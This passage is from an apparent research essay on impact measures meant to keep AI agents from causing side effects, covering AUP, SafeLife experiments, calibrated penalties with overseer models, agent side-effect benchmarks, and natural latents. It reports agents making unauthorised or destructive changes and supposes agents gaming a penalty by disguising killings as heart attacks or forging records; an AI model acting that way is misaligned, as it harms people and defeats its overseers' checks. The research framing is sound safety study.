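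Extra detail in the description of states leaves the penalty unchanged if each auxiliary goal gives a single value to each group of states that don't differ in what people really value. For example, if people don't care what color a vase is, such goals give green and blue vases the same value, so distinguishing the colors has no effect. If the goals are instead random functions of the finer description, some will give green vases a higher value, and repainting a vase will carry a penalty. Relative reachability can meet the same condition by counting whole groups as reachable instead of single states. But finding the right groups requires knowing what people value, and a formal theory of structure was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

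Another commenter on Turner's post raised the familiar objection that an AI with such knowledge might gain little from an impact measure. One reply was that errors in the auxiliary goals should do less damage than errors in the goal the agent maximises, so an impact measure could work with a rougher understanding.

AUP is meant to work without reference to any human values. It measures the agent's own ability to achieve goals, on the assumption that wrecking the environment or seizing power would change that ability for almost any set of goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options, which can differ from other people's. If an agent has no use for a footbridge and none of its auxiliary goals involves one, it can demolish the bridge without penalty, even if a village depends on it.

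### SafeLife and the learned encoding

The first test in a highly detailed world came in 2020. Wainwright and Eckersley had introduced a suite of side-effect tests in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. The suite is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that moves through the grid, can create or destroy cells, and can disturb a pattern just by walking next to it.

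Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earns reward for building gray cells in marked places, and in the fourth, for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells are, at the end of an episode, from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

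With billions of possible states, a random reward for each state would be hopeless to learn. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on what it saw. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses a picture to a few numbers, and another tries to redraw the picture from them. Here the encoder had to reduce each scene to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how high it could drive this number from any situation. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task, with a penalty for actions that changed how high it could drive the number.

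This is the closest this line of work has come to judging impact on compressed structure, but the penalty doesn't compare the compressed scenes themselves. Two scenes can have different codes with no penalty between them, as long as the agent could still reach the same codes from either.

The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The last column is for a simpler penalty based on the number of cells that differ from the starting state.

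| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Penalty for changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with random spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

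The last row bears most directly on irrelevant detail. There, devices called spawners keep producing yellow cells at random, so the grid departs from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent penalized for changed cells wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. In the other three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the number of changed cells is a good measure of damage, and the simple penalty prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better. A crude comparison of states can therefore work when the environment changes little on its own, but fail when it keeps changing at random.

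It is less clear that compression made AUP work. To check this, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture. In the first three tasks, the random sum barely reduced side effects, which suggests that the encoder captured something useful. But in the task with spawners, where filtering out noise should matter most, the random sum matched AUP on reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects, compared with 61% for AUP.

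They also varied the size of the encoding in the easiest building task, allowing 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In most settings, larger encodings came with more side effects, apparently because the agent had trouble learning goals based on them. This difficulty with learning doesn't show that the extra numbers recorded only noise. With a single number, the agent's reward fell as it trained on more environments, perhaps because one number could no longer describe them all. When every episode took place in a new environment, an encoding of 16 numbers could greatly reduce side effects without reducing reward. The best size therefore seems to grow with the variety of environments, as one would expect of a model that has to capture their regularities.

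Using one auxiliary goal worked well, but using four or eight worked poorly, which was the opposite of the result in the small gridworlds. This surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving.

The agents were also tested in the environments they had trained in, and the results varied by environment. The score counts only green cells, because SafeLife's designers decided that those were what mattered. The encoder had no information about that choice. It did well partly because green patterns are conspicuous in the scene and an agent that disrupts them also changes much else.

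### Difficulties that remained in 2021

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews this work and finds problems with every part of the penalty. Several of these problems concern detail.

When ordinary actions such as walking have chaotic effects, there may be no weight λ that allows these actions and still restrains harmful ones. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences better, since it foresees more of the chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world coarsely to address this, but Lindner and colleagues see two weaknesses. Chaotic effects can also show up in coarse features, such as the weather. An advanced system may also do better by changing its own features, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are.

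A coarse description can also omit information that matters. In one example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. A reaction that produces a tonne of poison would then receive a smaller penalty than one that produces three tonnes of oxygen. Adjusting λ can't fix this, because the penalty depends only on the mass released, not the substance. AUP can account for the substance if the designers choose suitable goals, but they have to specify those goals well enough to cover every situation.

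The choice of baseline also causes problems. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step stops the agent from undoing its task, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose a robot opens a door to fetch groceries, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. Predicting delayed effects is also difficult, because the usual method assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action. If the agent is about to jump, the prediction leaves out whatever it would do to land properly.

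Lindner and colleagues thought the most promising answer to chaos was Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier idea of comparing probabilities. As far as they knew, nobody had turned this into a working method.

### Calibrated penalties

The main recent extension of AUP takes a different route. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the agent's attainable rewards with scores from a panel of overseers:

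Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score that overseer i gives an action and a₀ is a safe default. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. An overseer can be a smaller language model, whose judgment now filters out irrelevant detail. For example, a model that scores actions for honesty will not normally change its score because some air has moved.

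The method also adjusts λ after each step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss on that step, α is the target rate of violations and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change over ten steps with one violation. Under the method's assumptions, the average loss over time is guaranteed to approach α or fall below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This addresses the long-standing concern that no fixed weight is both safe and useful.

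The main test with sequences of decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Five small language models monitored a larger one, each scoring it on a different ethical concern.

| Game | Target | Violations | Reward | Violations without penalty | Reward without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 21.5% | 54.0 |
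| *Pendragon Rising* | 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The method also stayed close to its targets when weaker models reviewed code written by an agent that was sometimes secretly told to insert vulnerabilities.

The paper compares its calibrated agent with ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed weight, on a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the calibrated one in summer (88 against 61) but less in winter (19 against 55), when it also visited fewer cells (19 against 36). Because the calibrated method aims at a fixed rate of harmful steps, it restricts the agent less when harm becomes rare. That may be reasonable for small harms, but the paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

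Calibration doesn't replace a good representation. Suppose a harmful action looks 5 points more useful than the default, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.5 in total. The penalty stops the action only once its weight, λ, reaches 10. At that weight, a harmless action whose scores differ by 1 has to be 10 points more useful than the default. If no overseer's score reflects the harm, no value of λ is enough. Since the penalty counts any difference in scores, an overseer that reacts to trivial features of an action also reintroduces irrelevant detail.

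### Side effects in language-model agents

In 2026 several groups measured side effects in agents that use email, calendars or a computer's command line. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks and counted any change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two fit the description. On the other tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

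*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 coding tasks. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that each task was designed to reveal. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another and doesn't add the same text again if someone runs it twice. The agent's script does this by emptying the second file. The researchers selected tasks that had already led weaker models to cause harm, so the 37% figure is not an estimate of everyday behaviour.

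Both tests avoid the problem of irrelevant detail by listing in advance what counts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies which objects and fields the agent may change, and allows a few routine bookkeeping changes. Chen and colleagues instead gave each task its own check for one harm. Neither test requires measuring the size of a change, and constant changes in a computer's temperature or memory contents don't affect the score.

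In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) put the list into the tools by labelling each one according to whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. They assign the labels by consequence. Sending an email counts as irreversible because people will have read it, even though it only adds one message to the mailbox. Small models trained with these tools learned to ask before irreversible actions, but this carried over only partly to tools they hadn't seen.

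Penalties for listed actions can also work in training. In *RLVP* (2026), penalizing a small model for breaking explicit rules cut its harmful actions to about a sixth, with no measurable loss of task success. However, the model rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty.

Lists suit an office or a code repository, where software records every change and someone can say which ones are allowed. They help little with an agent that acts on the physical world in ways nobody foresaw, which is the case general impact measures were originally meant for. SafeLife's encoder is still the most relevant experiment for that case, since it formed its representation without instructions on what to protect. But the things worth protecting in SafeLife were easy to see. A harder test would fill most of the scene with an elaborate, worthless background and make the fragile object small. An encoder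 that kept only the details most useful for reconstructing the scene would probably keep the background, much as the prediction score did in Li's artificial datasets.

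## When do people care about the particular detail?

SafeLife's encoder kept what was conspicuous and dropped the rest. Even an impact measure that perfectly separated structure from noise could fail, because people sometimes care about details that really are noise.

Suppose the penalty for an outcome y depends only on its statistic f(y) and the baseline. Two outcomes with the same statistic then get the same penalty, however much worse one of them is, and computing f better can't change this. In the example where 100 of 1,000 households have no power, the statistic is the number of outages. Suppose a patient in one of the households depends on a ventilator. Of the roughly 2⁴⁶⁴ outcomes with exactly 100 outages, a tenth leave the patient without power, and version A, which compares structures, gives them the same penalty as the rest. Version B also considers how typical the outcome is, but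 it doesn't penalize these outcomes more either, because an outage at the patient's address is as typical as an outage anywhere else.

Classical statistics avoids this problem because statisticians choose the question first. As Gács, Tromp and Vitányi explain, a statistic is sufficient only for a particular parameter. The number of heads is enough to estimate a coin's bias, but not to settle a bet on the third toss. The algorithmic definition of sufficiency doesn't refer to a parameter, so the third toss counts as noise no matter how much money depends on it.

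People can care about a detail that counts as noise because it has to match something else, has large effects, or belongs to a particular person or thing that nobody wants to exchange for another.

### Keys, maps and other matches

If an electronic lock stores a copy of a random 256-bit key, the owner cares about that particular key because it opens the lock. On its own, the key is pure noise, as typical as any other random key.

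Now describe the key and the stored copy together. A program that has printed the key once needs only a few more bits to print it again, so the pair has a complexity of about 256 bits, half that of two unrelated keys. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the overlap between two strings as their algorithmic mutual information:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. The table applies this to the lock, ignoring small terms. For version B, it assumes a distribution under which key and copy fail to match one time in a million.

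| Situation | Complexity of the pair | Mutual information | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and copy match | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Agent replaces the key only | 512 | 0 | about 20 |
| Agent replaces both with the same new key | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The minimal sufficient statistic of the matching pair is the set of all pairs with equal halves. If the agent replaces only the key, the statistic becomes the set of all pairs, which is a change in structure. Including the lock in the description therefore lets the measure register a detail that was previously noise. Version A still assigns the change only a few bits, because "the halves no longer match" is a short message.

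Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, studied two people who each hold one string and can communicate only where an eavesdropper hears everything. They showed that if the two people know how complex the strings are, separately and together, the longest secret key they can agree on is as long as the strings' mutual information, up to logarithmic terms. If both people hold the same random string, they can use it as the key immediately. If an agent overwrites one copy, the strings no longer match, and the two people have almost nothing left to build a key from.

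Two strings can share information without looking alike. In one example, Alice knows a random line in a finite plane and Bob knows a random point on that line. Each takes 2n bits to describe, but the two together take only 3n, because a point on a known line needs just one coordinate. Alice announces the slope of her line, Bob uses it and his point to work out the line, and they take the intercept as their secret key. Gács and Körner had shown in the 1970s that, for some pairs of strings, two people can't extract everything the strings share unless they communicate. An impact measure that examined each string separately could therefore miss the information they share.

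Kolmogorov observed that a map conveys a lot of information about a region, although the microscopic structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the ground. The exact wiggles of a coastline may be noise in a description of the coast, but a ship could run aground if its chart showed equally typical wiggles in the wrong places.

If an agent replaces the key and the stored copy together, the statistic doesn't change and the lock still opens. But any files the owner encrypted with the old key become unreadable, like the encrypted archive. The designers could add the files to the description, so that the structure includes the rule that the key decrypts them into readable text. Replacing only the key and the copy would then break that rule. But an agent could still replace the key, the copy and the files with another consistent set, in which the files decrypt into readable text the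 owner has never seen. Version B would again give a penalty of about zero.

### One letter, one ballot

Sickle-cell disease comes from a change to a single letter of the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In people who inherit the altered letter from both parents, red blood cells can become stiff and curved and block small vessels. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so specifying one letter and its replacement takes at most about 33 bits. Any two people's genomes differ in millions of places. In a good model of human genomes, most of these differences are noise, and a genome with the altered letter is about as typical as one without it.

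Elections are similarly sensitive to small details when two candidates are nearly tied. In Canada's 2025 general election, the Liberal candidate in Terrebonne, near Montreal, won by one vote. A supporter of the Bloc Québécois runner-up had mailed her ballot, but it came back to her because the election agency had printed the wrong postal code on the label. The Supreme Court later annulled the result, which Global News described as the first time since 1988 that the courts had overturned an election.

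Suppose 60,000 people vote and two candidates are about equally popular. If the voters choose independently, the number of votes for one candidate has a standard deviation of about 122, so one more vote counts as noise in a model that describes the ballots well. The number 30,000 is special because electoral law gives the seat to whoever gets more votes than that, not because of anything in the ballots themselves.

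Looking further ahead helps with some of these cases, since a detail can become structural over time. A description of the patient ten years later includes the curved blood cells and the damage they have done. But in a country with thousands of sickle-cell patients, one more is within normal variation, like one more household without power. In the election, the later description includes the winner, but the agent has changed the ballot and the winner together, so the winner is still the candidate with more votes. A later check might detect the change if the seat decided who formed the government, but not if the new government was as typical as the old one.

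### Valuing one thing and not another like it

Vereshchagin and Vitányi's picture of rain has its drops in different places from the original, which doesn't matter to viewers. But the same method would turn a picture of a particular wedding into one of a typical wedding attended by strangers. An agent could similarly replace an heirloom or an original manuscript with a typical object of the same class without changing the statistic. It could even replace everyone in a city with strangers, as long as the newcomers had the same mix of ages and occupations.

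The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that many theories of value make this kind of mistake. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argued that if we happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, we treat the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". He distinguished particular value, which a valuable thing has as the particular thing it is, from personal value, which it has because of its relation to someone. His example of personal value was an eraser he had kept for his whole academic career. He wrote, "I want my eraser, with its history," and would not have accepted another with exactly the same worn shape and dingy color.

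Cohen's bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's papers, expresses it as a condition for replacing x with y:

V(y) − V(x) > Δ(x)

Here V is the value each thing would have on an ordinary view, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets because it exists. If a statue is worth 100 and Δ is 20, Cohen would reject a replacement worth 110 but might accept one worth 130, while still regretting the loss. Δ works much like an impact penalty, but a penalty based on the minimal sufficient statistic sets Δ to about zero if the replacement is typical of the same class.

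It is harder to say which things should have a Δ above zero. In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) describes picking a bunch of beautiful wild flowers, which a child then steals. You would just pick another bunch, so existing and being beautiful are not enough to make a thing irreplaceable. Having a history is not enough either, because everything has one. Matthes calls this the proliferation problem, and impact measures have it too. If every object with its own history deserved protection, so would every air molecule. Matthes therefore counts a thing as irreplaceable only if no candidate substitute would be valuable in the same way. An umbrella is replaceable because another umbrella keeps off the rain just as well.

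Several philosophers think history explains Cohen's best examples. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could break up his *David* to make a better statue, *Eve*. Most people would object. In a second case, he has enough stone for both, finishes *Eve*, and at once thinks of something even better that would use up *Eve*'s stone. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to accept, although it too is a valuable existing thing. They argue that the cases differ because people have admired *David* for centuries. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, also explains many such cases by properties like historical significance. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) agrees that Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over more ordinary ones, but argues that a new case does.

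If people value an object for its history, another object with the right history might sometimes be an adequate substitute. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who values a dress because Princess Diana owned it. This person loses the dress but acquires another of Diana's dresses that is valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that they have much to regret.

Nebel also discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachment to them. People can only become attached to things they know, and nobody can know a replacement that doesn't exist yet. On this account, a description of the world that left out people's attachments would omit what makes an object worth keeping.

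### Could a duplicate replace someone you love?

Philosophers have argued about this question in the case of love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls something fungible if another relevantly similar object could replace it without loss of value, as two $5 bills can replace a $10 bill. If I love someone for being funny and kind, anyone equally funny and kind would seem to be an adequate replacement, and I would have a reason to "trade up" to someone funnier. Few people think of love this way. Robert Nozick observed that love attaches to the person one actually met and doesn't transfer to someone who scores higher on the same characteristics.

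One reply, from Jennifer Whiting and Neil Delaney, is that reasons for love include a shared history. On this view, many people might have the qualities that would justify my love, but I have a history with only one of them. According to the encyclopedia, this is partly right but may not be enough, since having loved someone in the past doesn't seem to justify loving them now. In *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, Wong argues that love is justified when two people interpret their past, understand their present and anticipate their future in similar ways.

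Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, points out that these replies work better against some replacements than others. Hugh LaFollette had asked whether Jane should drop her friend Sarah for Ruth, who has similar traits. Jane shouldn't, because Ruth doesn't share Jane and Sarah's experiences. But suppose a machine makes an exact duplicate of Sarah, including all her memories. The duplicate can reminisce with Jane exactly as Sarah could.

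Derek Parfit argues that if he loved a woman called Mary Smith, and she had a machine make a Replica of her, he ought to love the Replica. Grau disagrees. He says that on Parfit's view a shared past matters only for what it makes possible now and later, whereas for many people the past itself is part of what they love. Grau builds on Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. "Sarah" refers to one person because of how people came to use the name, and it wouldn't refer to a duplicate just because the duplicate fitted every description of Sarah. Similarly, love may start with someone's qualities and still become attached to the person.

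Niko Kolodny objects that "She is Jane" only identifies Jane and doesn't explain why anyone should love her. That is one motive for explaining love by the relationship instead. Unlike bare identity, a relationship can be part of a description.

### Does a wider description solve the problem?

Suppose the description of the world includes people's memories, photographs, letters and past lives. If a stranger took Sarah's place, Jane's memories would no longer match the person in front of her. If those memories shared a million bits of mutual information with Sarah, most of it would be lost. The same applies to replacing an original manuscript whose ink blots match those in an old photograph. Version B would then penalise many ordinary replacements, in which an agent changes one thing and leaves its surroundings alone, while Version A would still penalise them by only a few bits.

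An agent could avoid the mismatch by also changing the surroundings, such as by forging the heirloom's papers or altering Jane's memories to fit the stranger. This becomes harder if the description covers the past, because people and objects normally persist from one day to the next. A different Sarah who appears overnight breaks that regularity, even if Jane remembers nothing unusual.

Ordinary deaths don't make a history atypical. In a country where 1,000 people die on an average day, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 32 if the deaths are independent. A day with 1,010 deaths is less than a tenth of a bit more surprising than an average day. An agent that killed ten people and made the deaths look like heart attacks would therefore leave a typical history. The victims' friends would remember people who had died, but so do many other people. If the agent also prevented ten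 other deaths, the total would be unchanged.

People with no ties to others pose a further problem. Armstrong and Levinstein's nineteenth-century Londoner, who left no record, had little effect on the world we live in, but that life presumably mattered to the person who lived it. If nobody knows a hermit, there are no letters or memories for the hermit to match, so a wider description of the surroundings gives no reason to preserve the hermit. Nebel's own view does give a reason, which is concern for what is good or bad for the hermit, regardless of who else is attached to them.

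If the description covers only the present, Sarah and her exact duplicate are the same string, so no function of that string can distinguish them, whether it uses the structure, the noise or both. If the description includes the past, it records that one body disappeared and a machine assembled another. Designers would then have to decide whether to penalize the replacement, and Parfit and Grau would give them opposite advice.

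However much the designers add to the description, it will still have a model S, and an agent can exchange one typical member of S for another at almost no penalty, as with the households. The only way to prevent this is to shrink S until it contains a single outcome, which makes every detail structure, including the positions of the air molecules.

### Regularities that nobody values

Widening the description also adds matches that nobody wants to keep. The dents in a carpet match the feet of the sofa, and a clean patch on a dusty shelf matches the base of the vase that stood there. A robot that cleans the shelf destroys a match, just as a robot that changes a lock does.

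A large regularity can also matter little to people. Suppose a robot valet parks 1,000 cars in a garage where, in the baseline, each car independently has a 1% chance of facing south and otherwise faces north. The robot parks each car whichever way is quicker, and about 500 end up facing south in no particular pattern. Under the baseline distribution, −log P(y) is about 3,330 bits, while describing the arrangement takes about 1,000, so Version B's penalty is about 2,330 bits. That is more than thirty times the 69-bit penalty for cutting the power to another 100 households, even though drivers would hardly notice how the cars were parked.

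Even regularities that people enjoy may not be worth preserving. Nebel argues that we have no reason to keep sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements for as long as possible, though we may be sorry when they go. If an impact measure's baseline is the world without the agent's actions, the tide destroys the sandcastle in the baseline too. An agent that flattened it an hour early would get no penalty at a check made that evening, but an agent that built a wall to save it might. Graffiti on a wall that stays dry would last for years in the baseline, so the same measure would discourage an agent from cleaning it off.

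People sometimes want to eliminate a regularity. Until the 1970s, smallpox viruses with nearly identical genomes circulated among many people, so a model that included the virus would have given a shorter description of the world than one that didn't. Eradicating the disease removed that structure. If the baseline were a world in which smallpox kept spreading, version B would have penalised the eradication campaign for making the world untypical.

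Bader raises a similar question for Cohen: if existing good things deserve extra weight in their favor, do existing bad things deserve extra weight against them? Suppose a nuisance is worth −10 and counts for another −5 because it exists. Replacing it with a new nuisance worth −12 then looks like an improvement, from −15 to −12. But once the new one exists, it counts as −17, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. An agent that followed this rule could make the world steadily worse while judging each step an improvement.

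## Can the split be told what matters to people?

The shortest description of the world may leave out the patient on the ventilator and include which way a thousand cars face, because its length doesn't depend on what anyone values. Designers could correct this by adding some information about people. But they face Yudkowsky's dilemma again if they have to add a full account of human values, so it matters how much they have to specify for each correction to work.

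### Letting people choose the distance

The distortion measure d(x, y) used in rate-distortion theory can count pixels, but it can also follow people's judgements of how different two outcomes are. As an illustration, suppose that people who considered the 1,000 households settled on

d(x, y) = 10 × |n(x) − n(y)| + 1,000 × p(x, y)

Here n is the number of households without power, and p is 1 if the patient has power in only one of the two outcomes and 0 otherwise.

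| Change | Positions changed | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle in which the patient keeps power | about 180 | 0 |
| One more outage, elsewhere | 1 | 10 |
| 100 more outages, elsewhere | 100 | 1,000 |
| The patient loses power in place of someone else | 2 | 1,000 |

This distance ignores the harmless shuffle and responds to both kinds of harm, which neither version A nor version B did. It works because somebody put in the two facts that matter. But once people have supplied a distance between any two outcomes, the designers can use it as the penalty and no longer need the split.

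The split could still help if people compared only a few thousand pairs of outcomes and a computer had to estimate the rest. If 20 numbers describe each outcome, the computer may need to learn only about 20 weights, whereas it could never learn a separate weight for every air molecule. However, people's judgements can then protect only what the description includes. If it gives only the total number of outages, no choice of weights will protect the patient.

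People can also judge only the differences they know about. Two glasses of water look identical in a photograph even if one contains poison. The judges would need to know the consequences of each outcome, and an agent that prepared this information could leave some out.

Even so, people who disagree about which of two outcomes is better can often agree on how different the two are, as Alice's supporters and Bob's would about the election.

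### Keeping what predicts a chosen variable

Instead of comparing outcomes, people could name a variable Y that they want to be able to predict. The information bottleneck, a method from machine learning, then looks for the summary T of the full state X that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

I(X; T) is the number of bits T contains about X, I(T; Y) is the number of bits T contains about Y, and β sets the weight given to each bit of prediction about Y.

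Suppose X records whether the patient has power and whether a neighbour does. Each has power with probability one half, independently of the other. Y records whether the ventilator runs, which depends only on the patient's power. With β = 3, the four obvious summaries have the following scores, where lower is better.

| Summary T | Bits kept about X | Bits provided about Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
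| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The patient's power | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| The neighbour's power | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The information bottleneck keeps information about the patient's power and discards information about the neighbour's. If β were below 1, it would keep nothing. For large β, the best summary is a classical minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information about Y and as little else as possible. The bottleneck restores the chosen variable that Kolmogorov's version of the split lacked.

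People's only input is the choice of Y, so Y has to cover everything they want to protect. If Y is the ventilator, the agent could replace Jane's friend Sarah with a stranger without changing T. A broader Y, such as everyone's health over the next ten years, would cover more, but the method weighs events by how many bits they add to I(T; Y) rather than by how bad they are. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance adds at most about 0.00002 bits, so a network trained on this objective could ignore it with almost no loss.

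The summary may also stop working once an agent acts on it. An electricity meter outside the patient's house is normally as good as the wiring for predicting whether the ventilator runs, so T might record the meter reading. If an agent then cut the cable between the meter and the ventilator, T would not change.

### Information that reaches distant places

Wentworth's research on natural abstractions needs much less input from people. The hypothesis is that many kinds of minds, including human ones, end up with roughly the same summaries of the world, because only a little information about anything reaches places far away. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that a robust definition of abstraction would also provide a robust definition of impact, because people care about effects on large-scale things and not about the rattling of air molecules.

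Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns information passed through a long series of layers, each of which depends only on the one before, as in the children's game. Information survives in the long run only if the layers pass it on almost perfectly. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance of reversing a yes-or-no answer. After 300 layers, the answer is right about 50.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

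Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition that doesn't need a long chain. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

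Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so measuring either is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide no information about the molecules in the other. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and the theory allows for small errors.

The main theorem follows from an inequality. For any two latent variables Λ and Λ′,

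H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

If Λ meets the mediation condition and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, every term on the right is zero, so Λ determines Λ′. Two natural latents of the same parts therefore determine each other. The inequality also holds for individual strings, up to logarithmic terms, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy.

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which meets the mediation condition. If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any such variable Bob might use. Only natural variables have this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's variable would therefore have to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone,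 which is the redundancy condition.

Natural latents can keep details that the minimal sufficient statistic discards, such as the 256 random bits stored in both a key and its lock. Those bits are a natural latent of the pair, since either copy determines them. If an agent replaced both copies with the same new bits, a measure that compared latents would detect the change, which is useful if somebody had encrypted files with the old bits. The measure would also count the new random keys that computers generate whenever they open a secure connection.

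### When do natural latents exist?

Some pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we fix some quantity that each of them determines on its own. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, but neither batch determines it exactly. Both batches probably have the same median, but the median doesn't explain everything they have in common, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time usually gives the same median as one that lands heads 90% of the time.

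A weaker form of redundancy allows for such cases, requiring only that once you have seen one part, the other adds nothing about Λ. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a mirror that fogs, and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both happen at the same temperatures, looking at your skin after the mirror tells you nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. A variable for whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror is a natural latent in the strict sense.

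That post presented a proof that whenever a weak latent exists, a strict one exists too, with comparable errors, but one step was invalid. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, developed with language models and checked by the program Lean, in which the strict latent's errors total at most 1,771 times the weak latent's. Later contributors reduced this factor to 96, and it can't be lower than about 1.95. If the weak latent's errors total 0.001 bits, the first bound allows the strict latent's errors to total 1.771 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no variable, while the later bound allows 0.096 bits.

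The theorem makes it easier to find well-defined variables for an impact measure, but it doesn't rank them by importance. Natural latents also don't remove the butterfly effect. Whether it rains in a city today is close to a natural latent of the city's streets, since you can find out by checking any one of them. If a robot's movements eventually change which day it rains, a measure that compares latents with a baseline will count the change as impact.

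The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, and a different division can have different natural latents. Regions of space are a natural choice, because things directly affect only what is near them. But physicists also describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that point, a description that mixes information from every region.

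*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis that a wide variety of minds would converge on the same abstractions. An example from the AXRP interview shows how the most useful category can depend on one's purpose. It is better to group a whale with fish when studying its body shape, and with mammals when studying its metabolism. Wentworth considers both categories natural and thinks they can overlap. An impact measure would then need a criterion other than naturalness to choose between them.

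Human concepts may also depend on more than the things they describe. The concept of a tree probably depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice may depend heavily on human instincts and their evolutionary history. Justice could still become a natural abstraction, because billions of people act on the concept and anyone predicting their behavior would need it.

### Would an average over many goals find the same information?

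Wentworth also argues that averaging over many goals, as AUP does, should pick out natural abstractions without anyone having to list them. In a large world most things are far away, so most goals are mainly about distant things, which an agent can influence only through the information that reaches them.

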